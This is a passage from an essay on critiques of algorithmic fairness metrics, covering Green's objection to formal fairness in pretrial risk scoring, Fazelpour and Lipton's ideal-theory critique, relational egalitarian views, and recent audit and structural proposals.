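Some critics think better metrics and audits still leave out the most important part of fairness. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) objects that the field examines an algorithm only at the point of decision. He calls this "formal algorithmic fairness", by analogy with formal equality. Using American pretrial risk scores as his example, he argues that reforms that look fair from this narrow viewpoint can reproduce injustice. He would reform the decision and its stakes before choosing among metrics.

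In the bail example, if the court sent high-risk defendants reminders of their court dates instead of jailing them, the gap between the groups' false positive rates would stay at 22 percentage points, but a false positive would mean an unnecessary text message. Reform before the decision can also ease the mathematical conflict between metrics. If better schools raised group B's base rate in the training programme from 20% to 35%, a model with equal true positive rates and predictive values for both groups would have a false positive rate for group A less than twice that for group B, instead of four times as high.

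The best reply is that courts must decide cases now, and defendants' claims to fair treatment can't wait for better schools. Even a reformed court will probably detain a few people, and it will need to know whether it applies a stricter standard to one group. Green's objection is therefore a good reason to ask first whether the decision should exist in its present form, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did, but a weaker reason to stop measuring the fairness of decisions that will be made anyway.

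The philosopher Sina Fazelpour and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton raise a related objection, drawn from the debate about ideal theory in political philosophy. Ideal theory describes a just society. People who use fairness metrics often choose one feature of such a society, such as equal selection rates, and treat any departure from it as the problem to fix. Copying that feature alone in an unjust society can do harm. For example, hiding criminal records led some employers to guess at them from applicants' race. A gap in a metric also doesn't show who caused it or who should correct it.

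A defender of metrics can answer that recognizing an injustice requires some standard, but not a complete picture of a just society. A doctor can tell that one treatment is better than another without a theory of perfect health. This answer works for a director who treats a gap as a reason to investigate why the groups differ, but not for one who has software remove the gap automatically, which is the practice Fazelpour and Lipton have most reason to criticize.

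Relational egalitarians, such as Elizabeth Anderson, care whether people can live together as equals, without stigma or servility, and doubt that equality is mainly about how much each person gets. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black and white residents then had equal access to public pools because there were none. But the city had made clear that it would rather have no pools than shared ones, and Mittelstadt and colleagues count that message as a harm in itself. Similarly, a welfare office could investigate two groups at equal rates but send polite letters to one and unannounced inspectors to the other.

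Error rates would not show the difference between the letters and the inspectors, so the office would have to ask the people it investigates how its staff treated them. But the distribution of errors between groups affects relations too. If a city wrongly investigates one group three times as often as another, members of the first group will reasonably conclude that officials see them as suspects. A relational egalitarian can support false positive rate parity because unequal suspicion damages people's standing as equals.

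Recent proposals differ on how much has to change. Tomar treats hidden subgroup harm and overreaction to noise as defects of the audit report, and proposes nine items that every report should disclose. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis from June 2026, goes further and rejects treating people as isolated data points. For example, a route planner that sends every pedestrian down one street can ruin the shops on the next, even though it makes no prediction about any shopkeeper. The thesis proposes new measures and methods for networks and rankings. It accepts much of the structural diagnosis but still relies on measurement, and a critic like Green could still ask whether some of these systems should be making decisions at all.
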